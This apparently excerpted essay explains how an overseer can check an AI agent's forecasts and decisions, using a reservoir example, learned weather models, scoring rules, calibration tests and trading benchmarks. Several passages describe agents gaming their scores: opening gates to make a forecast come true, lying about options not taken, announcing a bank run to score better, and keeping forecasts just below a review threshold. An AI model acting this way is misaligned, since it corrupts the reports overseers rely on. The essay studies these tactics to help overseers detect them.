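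No AI model reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed only the slow growth that is normal for large weather systems. GraphCast and GenCast showed some faster growth, but it came from numerical noise and was unrelated to rain. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM also produced such noise on graphics processors, the chips that normally run these models, but not on ordinary processors.

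Selz and Craig also reduced the starting differences step by step to see how much further ahead each model could predict. ICON reached a limit at about 12 to 13 days, but Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no limit. If these two models were right, good enough measurements would allow forecasts to extend indefinitely.

Suppose an overseer uses such a model to run pairs of simulations that are identical except that one has a slightly larger release. In the real atmosphere, clouds would soon magnify and scramble the difference, but in the learned model the paired runs stay closely matched, which makes the standard error small. The overseer could then find a precise and statistically significant effect on the weather ten days later that exists only in the simulator.

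All the models in the study behaved similarly after about two days, and Selz and Craig see no evidence so far that the fault harms everyday forecasts, which start with much larger errors. The fault therefore matters most for the effects of small actions on the weather itself, and much less for the water level just below the dam, which an overseer can calculate with a river model. Selz and Craig ran the tests for a single starting date, although they averaged the results over the whole globe.

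To find the cause, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained twelve neural networks of identical design on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, varying only how much of the system the training data covered. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast those variables well but missed the rapid growth of small differences. Networks trained on all the variables at short intervals reproduced something like that growth, but their forecast errors were about seven times larger. The published versions of Pangu-Weather show the same trade-off. The version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacks the rapid growth. The version with one-hour steps comes much closer to reproducing it, but its forecasts are useful for only two days.

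An overseer who picks the simulator with the best forecast scores may therefore get one that is especially bad at showing how an action's effect fades. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution, however, that a learned model isn't necessarily wrong wherever it disagrees with a conventional one, since conventional models have known faults too.

Newer models that generate ensembles directly have not clearly solved the problem. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared 50-member ensembles from four of these models with one from the European weather centre's conventional model. For features thousands of kilometres across, the AI ensembles spread out realistically. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with the rapid early growth of small-scale differences, but the evidence comes mainly from the ensemble version of NeuralGCM.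 At scales of about 400 kilometres, its members started out too similar and did not spread apart as they should have. In the other three models, differences at that scale were already at their maximum at the start, so the comparison could not show how fast smaller differences would have grown.

Two checks would help an overseer spot a bad simulator. One is to run the same starting state twice with no change. Any difference is then noise from the hardware or software, and an effect of similar size isn't evidence that the action did anything. The other is to replace the release with something trivial, such as a slight warming of the air over a distant field. If the simulator's runs with and without the warming still match closely long after a good physics-based model's runs would have diverged, the overseer shouldn't use it to trace the effects of small actions that far ahead.

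### A test bed with a known truth

The best way to test an overseer's method is to try it where somebody knows the right answer. Meteorologists have long done something similar to estimate how useful a new satellite would be before its launch. One simulation stands in for nature, and a separate forecasting system receives only imperfect measurements of that simulation. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, extended this by letting a controller intervene in the simulated nature.

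They used Lorenz's three-variable system, whose path has two halves, or wings, one with *x* positive and one with *x* negative. Left alone, the system switches between them irregularly. The controller's task was to keep it in one wing, using only noisy measurements, in a cycle that repeats every 0.08 time units:

1. Measure all three variables, with a typical error of 1.4 in each, and combine the measurements with the previous forecast. This gives three equally plausible estimates of the current state and reduces the typical error to about 0.32.
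2. Run a forecast from each of the three estimates, usually for about 3 time units.
3. If none of the three switches wings, do nothing until the next measurement.
4. If at least one does, give nature seven small nudges before the next measurement. The direction comes from the difference between a forecast that switches and one that does not.

The controller kept the system in one wing throughout a run of 1,000 such cycles using nudges of size 0.05, less than a sixth of the error in its own estimate of the state. Miyoshi and Sun repeated the experiment 40 times for each combination of nudge size, forecast length and choice of variables. The controller rarely succeeded with nudges of 0.02 or with short forecasts. Nudges in random directions were ineffective at every stage, so the success came from choosing the direction well and correcting it after every measurement.

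Miyoshi and Sun sorted the controller's interventions into three kinds. In a success, the nudges prevented a switch that was about to happen. In a false alarm, nature would have stayed in its wing without the nudges. In the remaining cases, nature was still heading for a switch after the nudges.

Miyoshi and Sun tested whether those last interventions were useless by leaving them out, which is possible only when the experimenter can see in advance how the system will evolve. With nudges of up to 0.2, control failed much more often without them, because their effects had added up and made later nudges effective. Leaving out the false alarms made little difference. With nudges larger than 0.2, both kinds made control worse. An overseer who judged each intervention separately would therefore have misjudged many of them.

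Miyoshi and Sun built the experiment to study control, but it could also test an overseer's method. The overseer would get the same noisy measurements as the controller and run paired ensembles to estimate the chance of a switch with and without each set of nudges. The experimenter could then rerun the simulated nature without those nudges to see what would have happened. Over thousands of interventions, this would show how often the overseer's estimates were right and how far ahead they stayed useful. The experimenter could also give the overseer slightly wrong parameters or a learned simulator, or replace the controller with one that nudges at random, and see whether the overseer notices.

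Such a test would be too easy if the overseer's simulator used the same equations as the simulated nature, as the controller's did in Miyoshi and Sun's experiment. Passing would show only that the method works despite measurement errors and small ensembles. To learn how well it works with a faulty simulator, the experimenter would have to simulate nature with a different and preferably more detailed model.

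Results from simple systems may not carry over to real weather. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) used small nudges to avoid extreme events in a larger but still highly simplified system, in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*. Sawada and colleagues then tried a similar approach on a simulated tropical cyclone in a detailed weather model. They ran 101 simulations with slightly different moisture, picked one at random to stand in for the real atmosphere, and gave the controller the other 100 as its ensemble. Every hour for three days, the controller chose where to remove water vapour from the air just above the sea, within 500 kilometres of the storm's centre.

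The cyclone weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment, all except the one that confined the intervention to the smallest area. The successful interventions were large. They removed about half a gram of water per kilogram of air near the surface, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea there by roughly 25 to 50%, and the places to treat kept moving. Sawada and colleagues do not claim to have shown that anyone could control a real cyclone.

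All six versions used the same simulated storm, so we can't tell from this experiment how often the method would succeed. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the storm weakened similarly in five versions and there is a plausible physical explanation (less moisture meant weaker clouds around the eye). But with another storm, the sixth version might have worked and some of the five might have failed. Sawada and colleagues leave the success rate to later work, which would need many simulated storms, each run with and without the intervention.

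## Scoring the forecasts an agent makes before it acts

An overseer doesn't need a simulator to check the forecasts that an agent records for each option before acting. As in a simulation, each forecast needs an exact threshold and a deadline, and the overseer should keep the record where the agent can't change it.

Meteorologists' verification methods apply directly to the reservoir agent's storm forecasts. Extending them to forecasts of what the agent's own actions will do raises problems that weather forecasters rarely face.

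### Yes-or-no forecasts

Brier proposed a score in 1950 that is now usually written as (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The overseer averages the score over many nights, and lower is better. A 20% forecast of a storm scores 0.04 if the night stays dry and 0.64 if a storm comes.

Squaring the gap makes honesty the best policy. If the agent believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, its expected score is

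*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The agent's reported probability *p* affects its expected score only through (*p* − *q*)², where *q* is the probability it believes. This term is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If the score used the absolute error instead of the squared error, an agent that believes the chance is 20% would expect a score of 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which is lowest when it reports 0%. A scoring rule is proper if no other report does better on average than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

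The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the agent gave to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers already use it to train large language models. An agent that gives a storm zero probability receives an infinite penalty if the storm occurs, so a single mistake can outweigh years of good forecasts.

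An average Brier score doesn't show what is wrong with a poor forecaster. For that, the overseer can group the nights by forecast. Suppose storms came on 20 of 100 nights:

| Forecast | Nights | Storms | Observed frequency | Squared gap from forecast | Squared gap from overall 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 0.0225 | 0.0625 |

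The score then splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the average of the fifth column, weighted by the number of nights in each row. It comes to 0.0045 and would approach zero for a perfectly calibrated agent. *Resolution* is the same weighted average of the last column. It comes to 0.0175 and measures how well the forecasts separate stormy nights from quiet ones. *Uncertainty* is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and depends only on the weather. The total is 0.0045 − 0.0175 + 0.16 = 0.147.

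An agent that forecast 20% every night would have perfect reliability and no resolution, and would score 0.16. A skill score compares an agent with such a baseline, using the difference between their scores, here 0.147 and 0.16.

The table is only weak evidence that the agent is overconfident when it forecasts 60%. If the true chance of a storm were 60% on each of those 20 nights, there would still be nine or fewer storms about one time in eight. A perfectly calibrated agent making the same forecasts would have an average reliability term of about 0.005 through luck alone, slightly more than this agent's.

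The size of a calibration error is also a poor guide to the harm it does. With the reservoir's threshold of 12.5%, the agent releases water whether it forecasts 45% or 60%. An agent that forecast 10% when the true frequency was 15% would have a much smaller error, but it would hold water back on nights when it should release it.

### Forecasts of a quantity

Often the overseer wants to know how high the river will rise, not just whether it will pass a mark. The agent can then give a probability for every level, and the overseer can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

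CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

*F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the river stays at or below *z*, *y* is the level it actually reached, and the last term is 1 if *y* ≤ *z* and 0 otherwise. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that the CRPS amounts to adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. If the agent considers 2, 3 and 4 metres equally likely and the river reaches 3, the score is 0.22 metres. A forecast of exactly 3.5 metres would score 0.5 metres, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is the size of its error.

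A rank histogram shows what kind of mistake the agent tends to make. Suppose that each night the agent lists nine equally likely river levels, perhaps from an ensemble. Sorted by size, they leave ten slots where the real level can fall: one below them all, eight between neighbours and one above them all. If the forecasts are calibrated, each slot is equally likely, so over 200 nights the histogram should show about 20 results in each. Even with a perfect ensemble, the real level will fall outside the range of the nine forecasts on about one night in five.

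| Shape of the histogram | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Flat | The forecasts have about the right centre and width |
| U-shaped | The forecasts are too narrow, so the river is too often outside their range |
| Dome-shaped | The forecasts are too wide |
| Sloping down to the right | The forecasts are too high, so the river is usually near the bottom of their range |
| Sloping up to the right | The forecasts are too low |

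An agent that forecasts too high in winter and too low in summer also produces a U-shaped histogram, even if its forecasts have the right width, so the overseer should draw a separate histogram for each season. A flat histogram doesn't prove skill, because forecasts that repeat the long-run frequencies also produce one.

The overseer should also check whether the agent's forecasts are wider on nights when its errors are larger. If the real level behaves like another member of an *m*-member ensemble, the average squared error of the ensemble's mean should be (1 + 1/*m*) times the average variance of the members. This should hold separately for nights with narrow and wide spreads. An agent that reports the same spread every night could have the right spread on average without showing which nights are risky.

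### Forecasts for the options not taken

These checks can test only the forecast for the option the agent took. This leaves room for dishonesty as well as error, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*.

In one example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, depending on which looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, and the company pays an expert for improving on them. The expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the solar forecast is never tested. If the expert instead reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company chooses solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for the better solar forecast.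 The company then makes the worse investment, and because it doesn't invest in wind, no result can expose the lie.

Othman and Sandholm had already shown that no strictly proper score exists when the forecasts fully determine the choice. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, then worked out all the proper scores for any way of turning forecasts into decisions. They found that a strictly proper one always exists if every option keeps some chance of being chosen. The simplest version divides the ordinary score by the probability of the option taken:

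weighted score = ordinary score / probability of choosing that option

Suppose the overseer's rule gives the option that looks better a 95% chance of being chosen and the other a 5% chance. The ordinary score for the less likely option is multiplied by 20 on the 5% of nights when that option is chosen, so on average it counts once a night. The agent's expected total is the same as if the overseer could test both forecasts every night. Chen, Kash and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the assistant gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

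The weights matter because the agent's forecasts decide which option gets the 95%. Without the weights, the agent could improve its score by steering the choice towards whichever option it can forecast more accurately. The overseer's estimates would also be biased, since most of the nights without a release would be quiet ones on which holding was the obvious choice.

In this research, an expert makes the forecasts and someone else makes the decision. When one agent does both, the overseer has to fix the rule in advance and use a random draw that the agent can't influence. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies this kind of score to learning agents, but only in simulations.

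The method makes the scores noisy. Even if the forecasts for one option would earn the same ordinary score every night, their weighted score is zero on most nights and very large on a few. The table shows how many nights are needed to bring the standard error of the average weighted score down to 10%.

| Chance of choosing the option | Weight | Nights needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 100 |
| 20% | 5 | 400 |
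| 5% | 20 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 100 | 9,900 |

Ordinary scores also vary from night to night, so the real numbers would be higher.

Choosing at random also causes losses. With a 20% chance of a storm, holding loses 6 units more on average than releasing, so holding at random 5% of the time adds an average loss of 0.3 units a night. With a 60% chance, it adds 1.9 units. If holding might burst the dam, no overseer should do it just to test a forecast, and Chen, Kash and colleagues acknowledge that a threat to take a bad option at random may not be credible. The overseer could randomise only on nights when the options look almost equally good, as some field trials do, but this would test the forecasts only on those nights.

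The overseer can instead ask about something that will be visible whatever the agent does. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of such proxies, which lets the decision maker take the best-looking option every time. At the reservoir, rainfall upstream would be a good proxy. The agent forecasts the rain, the overseer scores that forecast every night, and a river model converts it into a predicted water level for each option. This works only as well as the river model does. The approach suits a reservoir better than a market, where a large trade may change almost everything the overseer could use as a proxy.

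### When the agent can influence the result

The usual proof that a score is proper assumes that the forecaster can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. An agent breaks it directly, because the actions it chooses can affect the event it forecasts.

Under the Brier score, the reservoir agent can improve its score by opening the gates to make its forecast come true. If it leaves the gates as they are, the river has a 20% chance of passing the warning mark, and an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.16. If it opens the gates fully, the river is certain to pass the mark, and a forecast of 100% scores zero, the best possible score. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) gives a general version of this example, in which the best action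 has many equally likely results, a bad action has one certain result, and an adviser rewarded according to the Brier score always recommends the bad action.

When the agent can only meet or miss its goal, a small change to the score solves the problem. Chen and Kash describe a score, proposed by Othman and Sandholm, that gives 2*p* − *p*² after a success and −*p*² after a failure, where *p* is the forecast chance of success. This is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better, plus one point for success. If an action has a chance *q* of success, an honest agent's expected score is *q*². This is 0.64 for holding and zero for opening the gates, so the agent does best by picking the option most likely to succeed and forecasting it honestly. It still has no strict incentive to forecast the other option honestly.

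Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a score never gives an adviser a reason to recommend a worse action, it can strictly reward honesty only about how good the recommended action's results are on average. It can't do this for, say, their variance or the probability of a particular disaster. They also show that every such score amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the outcome. Shares align the agent's incentives with the overseer's, but they also make its reward depend on results, and so partly on luck. Overseers who want detailed forecasts should therefore score them separately and not let that score influence which action the agent takes.

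Sometimes a forecast changes the result merely because people read it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues use the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces a probability *p*, readers react, and the true probability becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

If the AI announces a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, that becomes the true chance. An honest forecaster could pick 10%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.09. But the AI gets the best (lowest) expected score, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the true chance to about 95%. It would therefore score better by making a run very likely than by giving a truthful forecast that leaves the bank fairly safe.

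Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score, not just the Brier score, has cases like this, including some in which only one forecast would make itself true. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never an honest one, unless it is at 0% or 100%. In their simple simulations, errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common. If the forecast has limited influence, the overseer can design scores that keep the error as small as they like, but only for questions with two possible answers. That is a reason to ask an agent whether the river will pass 4 metres rather than which of five bands it will end up in. For yes-or-no questions, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also constructs a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model that includes audits.

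For many agents, a simpler precaution is to keep the forecasts sealed until the results are in. A sealed forecast can't start a bank run, although the agent can still act to make it come true.

An agent may also have a stake in the decision its forecast informs. One trained to keep the reservoir full has a reason to understate the chance of a storm if a person will use its forecast to set the gates. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) addresses this with scores that make honesty worthwhile even for an expert with such a stake. According to Chen, Kash and colleagues, the method compensates the expert for decisions it dislikes, and assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast. That assumption holds for a storm but not for the river level, which depends on how the gates are set.

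### Calibration without knowledge

Calibration is easy to check, but a calibrated agent's forecasts can still carry little information. If storms came every second night, an agent that forecast a 50% chance of a storm every night would be perfectly calibrated but would have missed the pattern.

In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved the much stronger result that a forecaster can guarantee calibration "no matter what the weather will be", as *Calibeating* puts it. The forecaster needs only its own past record and some random numbers, and the weather must not depend on the random draw used for the current forecast.

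One way for an agent to calibrate its storm forecasts, without any information about the coming weather, is to choose randomly between neighbouring forecasts based on their past records. Suppose storms have come too often on nights when the agent forecast 20%, and too rarely on nights when it forecast 30%. Tonight the agent picks one of these two forecasts at random. A storm would worsen the record of the 20% forecast if the agent picked it, but improve the record of the 30% forecast if it picked that one. A dry night would do the opposite. If the agent picks between the two with the right odds, the harm and the benefit almost cancel on average, whatever the weather does. Unless one of its forecasts already has a perfect record, the agent can always find such a pair of neighbouring forecasts, because storms can't come too rarely for a forecast of 0% or too often for one of 100%. Over time,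 the calibration error shrinks to about the size of the gap between neighbouring forecasts.

Suppose a test runs for a finite time and passes any forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever process produces the data. Sandroni (2003) proved in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* that an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it too, so better tests of this kind don't help. The proof treats the problem as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew nature's strategy could pass by reporting the true probabilities. A minimax theorem, which lets the order of play be reversed, then shows that a single randomised method does about as well against every possible strategy. Olszewski (2015) surveys many results of this type in *Calibration and Expert Testing*.

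The theorems mainly assume that the tester is judging one forecaster, sees only one forecast per period, and has to be fair whatever kind of data comes up. Tests that drop one of these assumptions can catch an ignorant forecaster.

The most practical change is to test the agent alongside a second forecaster. Researchers have extended the calibration test to two or more forecasters by grouping nights by the combination of forecasts, and proved that false experts can't manipulate the result. On nights when the agent forecasts a 20% chance of a storm and the official weather service forecasts 60%, at least one of them must be wrong, and the overseer can tell which from how often storms occur on those nights. An overseer of a reservoir agent nearly always has an official forecast to use.

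A tester can also assume more about the data. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) constructs a test that ignorant forecasters can't manipulate if the data are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. That assumption would suit repeated throws of a possibly loaded die but not weather, because storms come in clusters.

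The remaining option is to require the forecaster's complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) shows that a test of such theories can be likely to pass the true one without giving an ignorant forecaster a strategy that is likely to pass whatever happens. Few human experts could write down a complete theory, but an AI agent's program is close to being one. If the overseer freezes a copy of the program, including its random numbers, anyone can run it on an invented season of weather and see what it forecasts. The drawback is that the result sets no limit on how long it could take to expose an ignorant forecaster.

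How much this matters depends on how the developer trained the agent. An agent is unlikely to discover the trick with neighbouring forecasts by accident, but it might learn something similar if training rewarded it for calibration alone. Rewarding the full Brier score is safer because the score also depends on resolution, which the trick doesn't guarantee.

### Scoring only the disasters

Most people look at forecasts only after something has gone wrong. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. If people judge forecasts only when a catastrophe has happened, the best strategy is always to predict one. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and use the L'Aquila case to illustrate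 it.

The Brier score is normally proper, meaning that an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its true probability, but it stops being proper if the overseer uses outcomes to choose which nights to score. On a stormy night, the score is (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of a storm and lower scores are better. An agent that forecasts a storm with 100% probability every night scores 0 on stormy nights, while an agent that honestly forecasts 20% scores 0.64. If storms occur on one night in five, the first agent averages 0.8 over all nights and the honest agent averages 0.16.

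Lerch and colleagues tested this by comparing three forecasters on 10,000 simulated cases of a quantity that was only partly predictable. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, and the uninformed one knew only the long-run distribution. The extremist knew as much as the perfect forecaster but deliberately shifted every forecast upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the quantity. The table gives their average CRPS, where lower is better.

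| Forecaster | All cases | Only the highest 5% of results | Threshold-weighted, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Uninformed | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecaster scores by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. When Lerch and colleagues made the quantity highly predictable, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extreme cases too. The dilemma is therefore worst where predictability is weak, as it normally is in a chaotic system a few days ahead.

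The last column shows the remedy. A threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the inside of the integral by a weight that depends on the threshold *z*, not on what happened:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ *w*(*z*)(*F*(*z*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

If the overseer cares about floods above 4 metres, *w*(*z*) can be 1 from 4 metres up and 0 below. The score then doesn't depend on how well the agent tells 1 metre from 2, but it still includes every night's forecast. When the river stays low, any probability the agent gave to a flood worsens its score.

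Suppose the river will either stay at 3 metres or, with a 2% chance, reach 5. On flood nights, an agent that always forecasts a flood gets a weighted score of 0 and an honest one gets 0.96, where lower is better. Averaged over all nights, the alarmist scores 0.98 and the honest agent 0.0196, a gap that quickly makes the alarmist easy to spot. An agent that never forecasts a flood averages 0.02, which is almost as good as the honest agent's score. Catching that agent would take years, because the expected difference between the two scores reaches twice its standard error only after about 780 independent nights.

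Other ways of selecting the important cases can also be gamed. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency comparing two systems on heavy rain, defined as at least 20 millimetres in an hour. If the agency counts only the hours when either system forecast heavy rain, a system can forecast exactly 20 to bring an hour into the comparison whenever that forecast is likely to beat its rival's. If the agency counts only the hours when one particular system forecast heavy rain, that system's developers can forecast 19.9 to keep an hour out. Similarly, if an overseer reviews only the nights when an agent forecast danger, the agent can avoid review by keeping its forecasts just below the danger threshold. Grouping nights by forecast still works for checking calibration, as long as every night is included in a group.

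Many agents will forecast a single number without probabilities. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to avoid the dilemma for such forecasts, but Taggart found one. Taggart's method splits the ordinary squared error into parts for different ranges, such as rain below and above 20 millimetres, and each part still rewards a forecaster for reporting the average it actually expects.

Researchers disagree about how much a weighted score adds. Lerch and colleagues found that, in most of their simulations, weighted scores were no better than an ordinary proper score at telling a good forecaster from a bad one. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, reply that those simulations left out the case where weighting helps, which is when a forecaster is good in the range that matters and poor elsewhere. For example, an agent that forecasts floods well but misjudges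 the river in dry summers could rank below a mediocre rival on the ordinary score but above it on a score weighted toward floods. If the overseer uses the agent only for flood control, the weighted score gives the more useful ranking.

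## Comparing an agent with a baseline

In the previous section's example, the reservoir agent's storm forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.147, which is better than the 0.16 for forecasting 20% every night. It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the improvement is large or small. A skill score puts it on a scale. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* describes it as the gain over a reference as a proportion of the total possible gain:

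skill score = (agent's score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score)

A perfect Brier score is 0, so the agent's skill score is (0.147 − 0.16)/(0 − 0.16), or about 0.08. This means the agent's Brier score is about 8% of the way from the baseline's score to a perfect one. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores* explains that the skill score can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, and that a negative value means one might as well use the baseline.

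### Weak baselines and easy periods

Meteorologists normally use a baseline that takes no skill. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian weather research body, gives three examples: random chance, climatology and persistence. Climatology is the long-run average or frequency. The US Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* gives a 30-year average as the usual standard. Persistence is the forecast that nothing will change, for example that tomorrow's river level will be the same as today's.

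Whether an agent appears skillful can depend on which baseline the overseer uses. Suppose a river's level has variance *s*² and a correlation of *r* from one day to the next. Climatology, which always forecasts the long-term average, has a mean squared error of *s*². Persistence, which forecasts that tomorrow's level will equal today's, has an error of 2(1 − *r*)*s*², so it is the stronger baseline whenever *r* is above 0.5. With *r* = 0.9, its error is 0.2*s*². An agent with an error of 0.25*s*² then has a skill score of 0.75 against climatology but −0.25 against persistence, so the overseer would get better forecasts by using today's level.

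Forecasters also look more skilled than they are when conditions are easy to predict. Northern Vermont University's *The "Climatology" Technique* gives a hypothetical example in which it rains on only one summer day in a hundred in Los Angeles. Anyone who always forecast "no rain" there in summer would be right about 99% of the time.

An overseer who pools easy and hard periods can overrate an agent. Suppose storms come on 35% of nights in the wet half of the year and 5% in the dry half, for an average of 20%. An agent that looks only at the calendar and forecasts 35% or 5% has an average Brier score of 0.1375. Its skill score against a constant forecast of 20% is 0.14, higher than the 0.08 above, although it can't tell one night from another within the same season. Hamill and Juras (2006) warn in *Measuring forecast skill* that many common measures overstate skill in this way when the long-run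 frequency differs between places or dates. If the overseer uses each season's own frequency as the baseline, the calendar agent's skill score drops to zero.

A trend can have a similar effect. Barnston (2010) found that seasonal temperature forecasts had more skill than rainfall forecasts, partly because they correctly gave higher odds of unusual warmth as the climate warmed. Anyone who knew about the trend would have shown some of that skill.

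### Relative economic value

The same formula works for decisions if the overseer puts costs in place of scores. Meteorologists use it to measure how much a forecast is worth to someone who acts on it, and call the result the relative economic value:

value = (baseline cost − agent's cost) / (baseline cost − cost with perfect foresight)

The baseline should be the best fixed action. *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations* (Briggs and Ruppert) defines skill as improvement over the optimal naive prediction, which depends on how common the event is and what a mistake costs. At the reservoir, always releasing water costs 14 units a night on average and never releasing costs 20, so the baseline is 14. With perfect foresight, the agent would release only on stormy nights, at an average cost of 0.2 × 30 = 6. An agent that averages 10 has a value of (14 − 10)/(14 − 6) =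 0.5.

If the overseer used "never release" as the baseline, the same agent would have a value of 0.71. An agent that opened the gates every night without looking at a forecast would have a value of 0.43, all of it due to the weak baseline.

Short records can mislead even with the right baseline. In a month without storms, an agent that never releases water has no costs. An agent with perfect foresight would have none either, so the first agent's value for that month is 1, the maximum, even though never releasing is the worse of the two fixed policies in the long run.

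### Why perfect foresight is the wrong ceiling

Even the best possible forecast leaves some uncertainty about tonight's storm, so a value of 0.5 could be close to the best any agent can do, or far below it.

Suppose the best possible forecast gives a 5% chance of a storm on four nights out of five and 80% on the fifth. The average is still 20%. The best policy is to hold on the low-risk nights, which costs 5 on average, and release on the fifth, which costs 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26 on average. The policy's overall average cost is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 26 = 9.2. Measured against perfect foresight, an agent that follows this policy has a value of 0.6. If the overseer replaces the perfect-foresight cost of 6 in the formula with 9.2, the agent whose cost averages 10 has a value of 4/4.8, or 0.83.

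The best achievable performance falls the further ahead the agent must act. If the agent had to set the gates a month in advance, beyond the predictability horizon for storms, the best forecast would be a 20% chance of a storm every night, and the best policy would be to release water every time. The baseline and the best policy would then both have a loss of 14, so there would be no skill to measure.

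The overseer has to estimate this ceiling. One method from meteorology treats one member of an ensemble as the real weather and measures how well the other members predict it. The estimate depends on the model, and a learned model in which small differences grow too slowly would make the estimate too high. A more practical choice is the best available forecast, such as the official one, combined with the 12.5% threshold. Somebody has already reached this standard, and an agent can beat it. The standard can also be demanding. If the official forecast were as good as the one in the example, the simple rule would average 9.2, and the agent with a value of 0.5 would be worse than the rule.

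### Trading agents that made money

Stock trading is a useful test of these ideas because the overseer can calculate what most baselines would have earned. A small trade hardly moves a large company's share price, so the market would have moved in much the same way without the agent. The agents in the following studies give a large language model recent prices and news, ask it what to buy or sell, and carry out its orders in a simulated account.

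*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 20 large US stocks from March to June 2025. The baseline was to buy equal amounts of all 20 at the start and hold them. It returned 0.4%. Eight of the models returned more, and the best returned 2.5%. *STOCKBENCH* nevertheless reports in its abstract that most models struggle to beat the baseline, but in its results section that most beat it.

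The differences are small compared with the noise. Kimi-K2, the top-ranked model, averaged 1.9% over three runs with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so its lead over the baseline is about one and a half standard errors. That standard error covers only the variation between runs in the same four months, not the variation from one period to another. When Chen and colleagues compared a falling market with a rising one, every agent did worse than the baseline in the falling market and better in the rising one, and one model went from last place to first. The simulation also had no trading costs.

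*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models on live prices for 50 trading days, so the agents couldn't see future prices. All 21 made money in US stocks, with returns from 1.78% to 6.25%. But the results table gives no return for an index or for holding the same stocks, so a reader can't tell how much of the gain came from the market. The same models bet on Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of news events, and only four made a profit.

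Yu and colleagues tested whether the agents were guessing by replacing each day's holdings with those the agent had chosen some days earlier, effectively a persistence baseline for decisions. On Polymarket, the delay reduced returns by about 2%, which suggests that the agents were doing more than guessing. In stocks, a two-day delay had almost no effect, raising the average return slightly.

An agent can earn a high return and still earn less than a simple baseline, such as buying shares and holding them. In the two-month test in *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the best agent made 40.83% on Tesla shares, while buying and holding them made 46.88%. The agent's returns were smoother, which is an advantage, but its lower total return is at odds with the paper's conclusion that agents consistently outperform buying and holding.

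### How rta-bench-1 separates skill from the market

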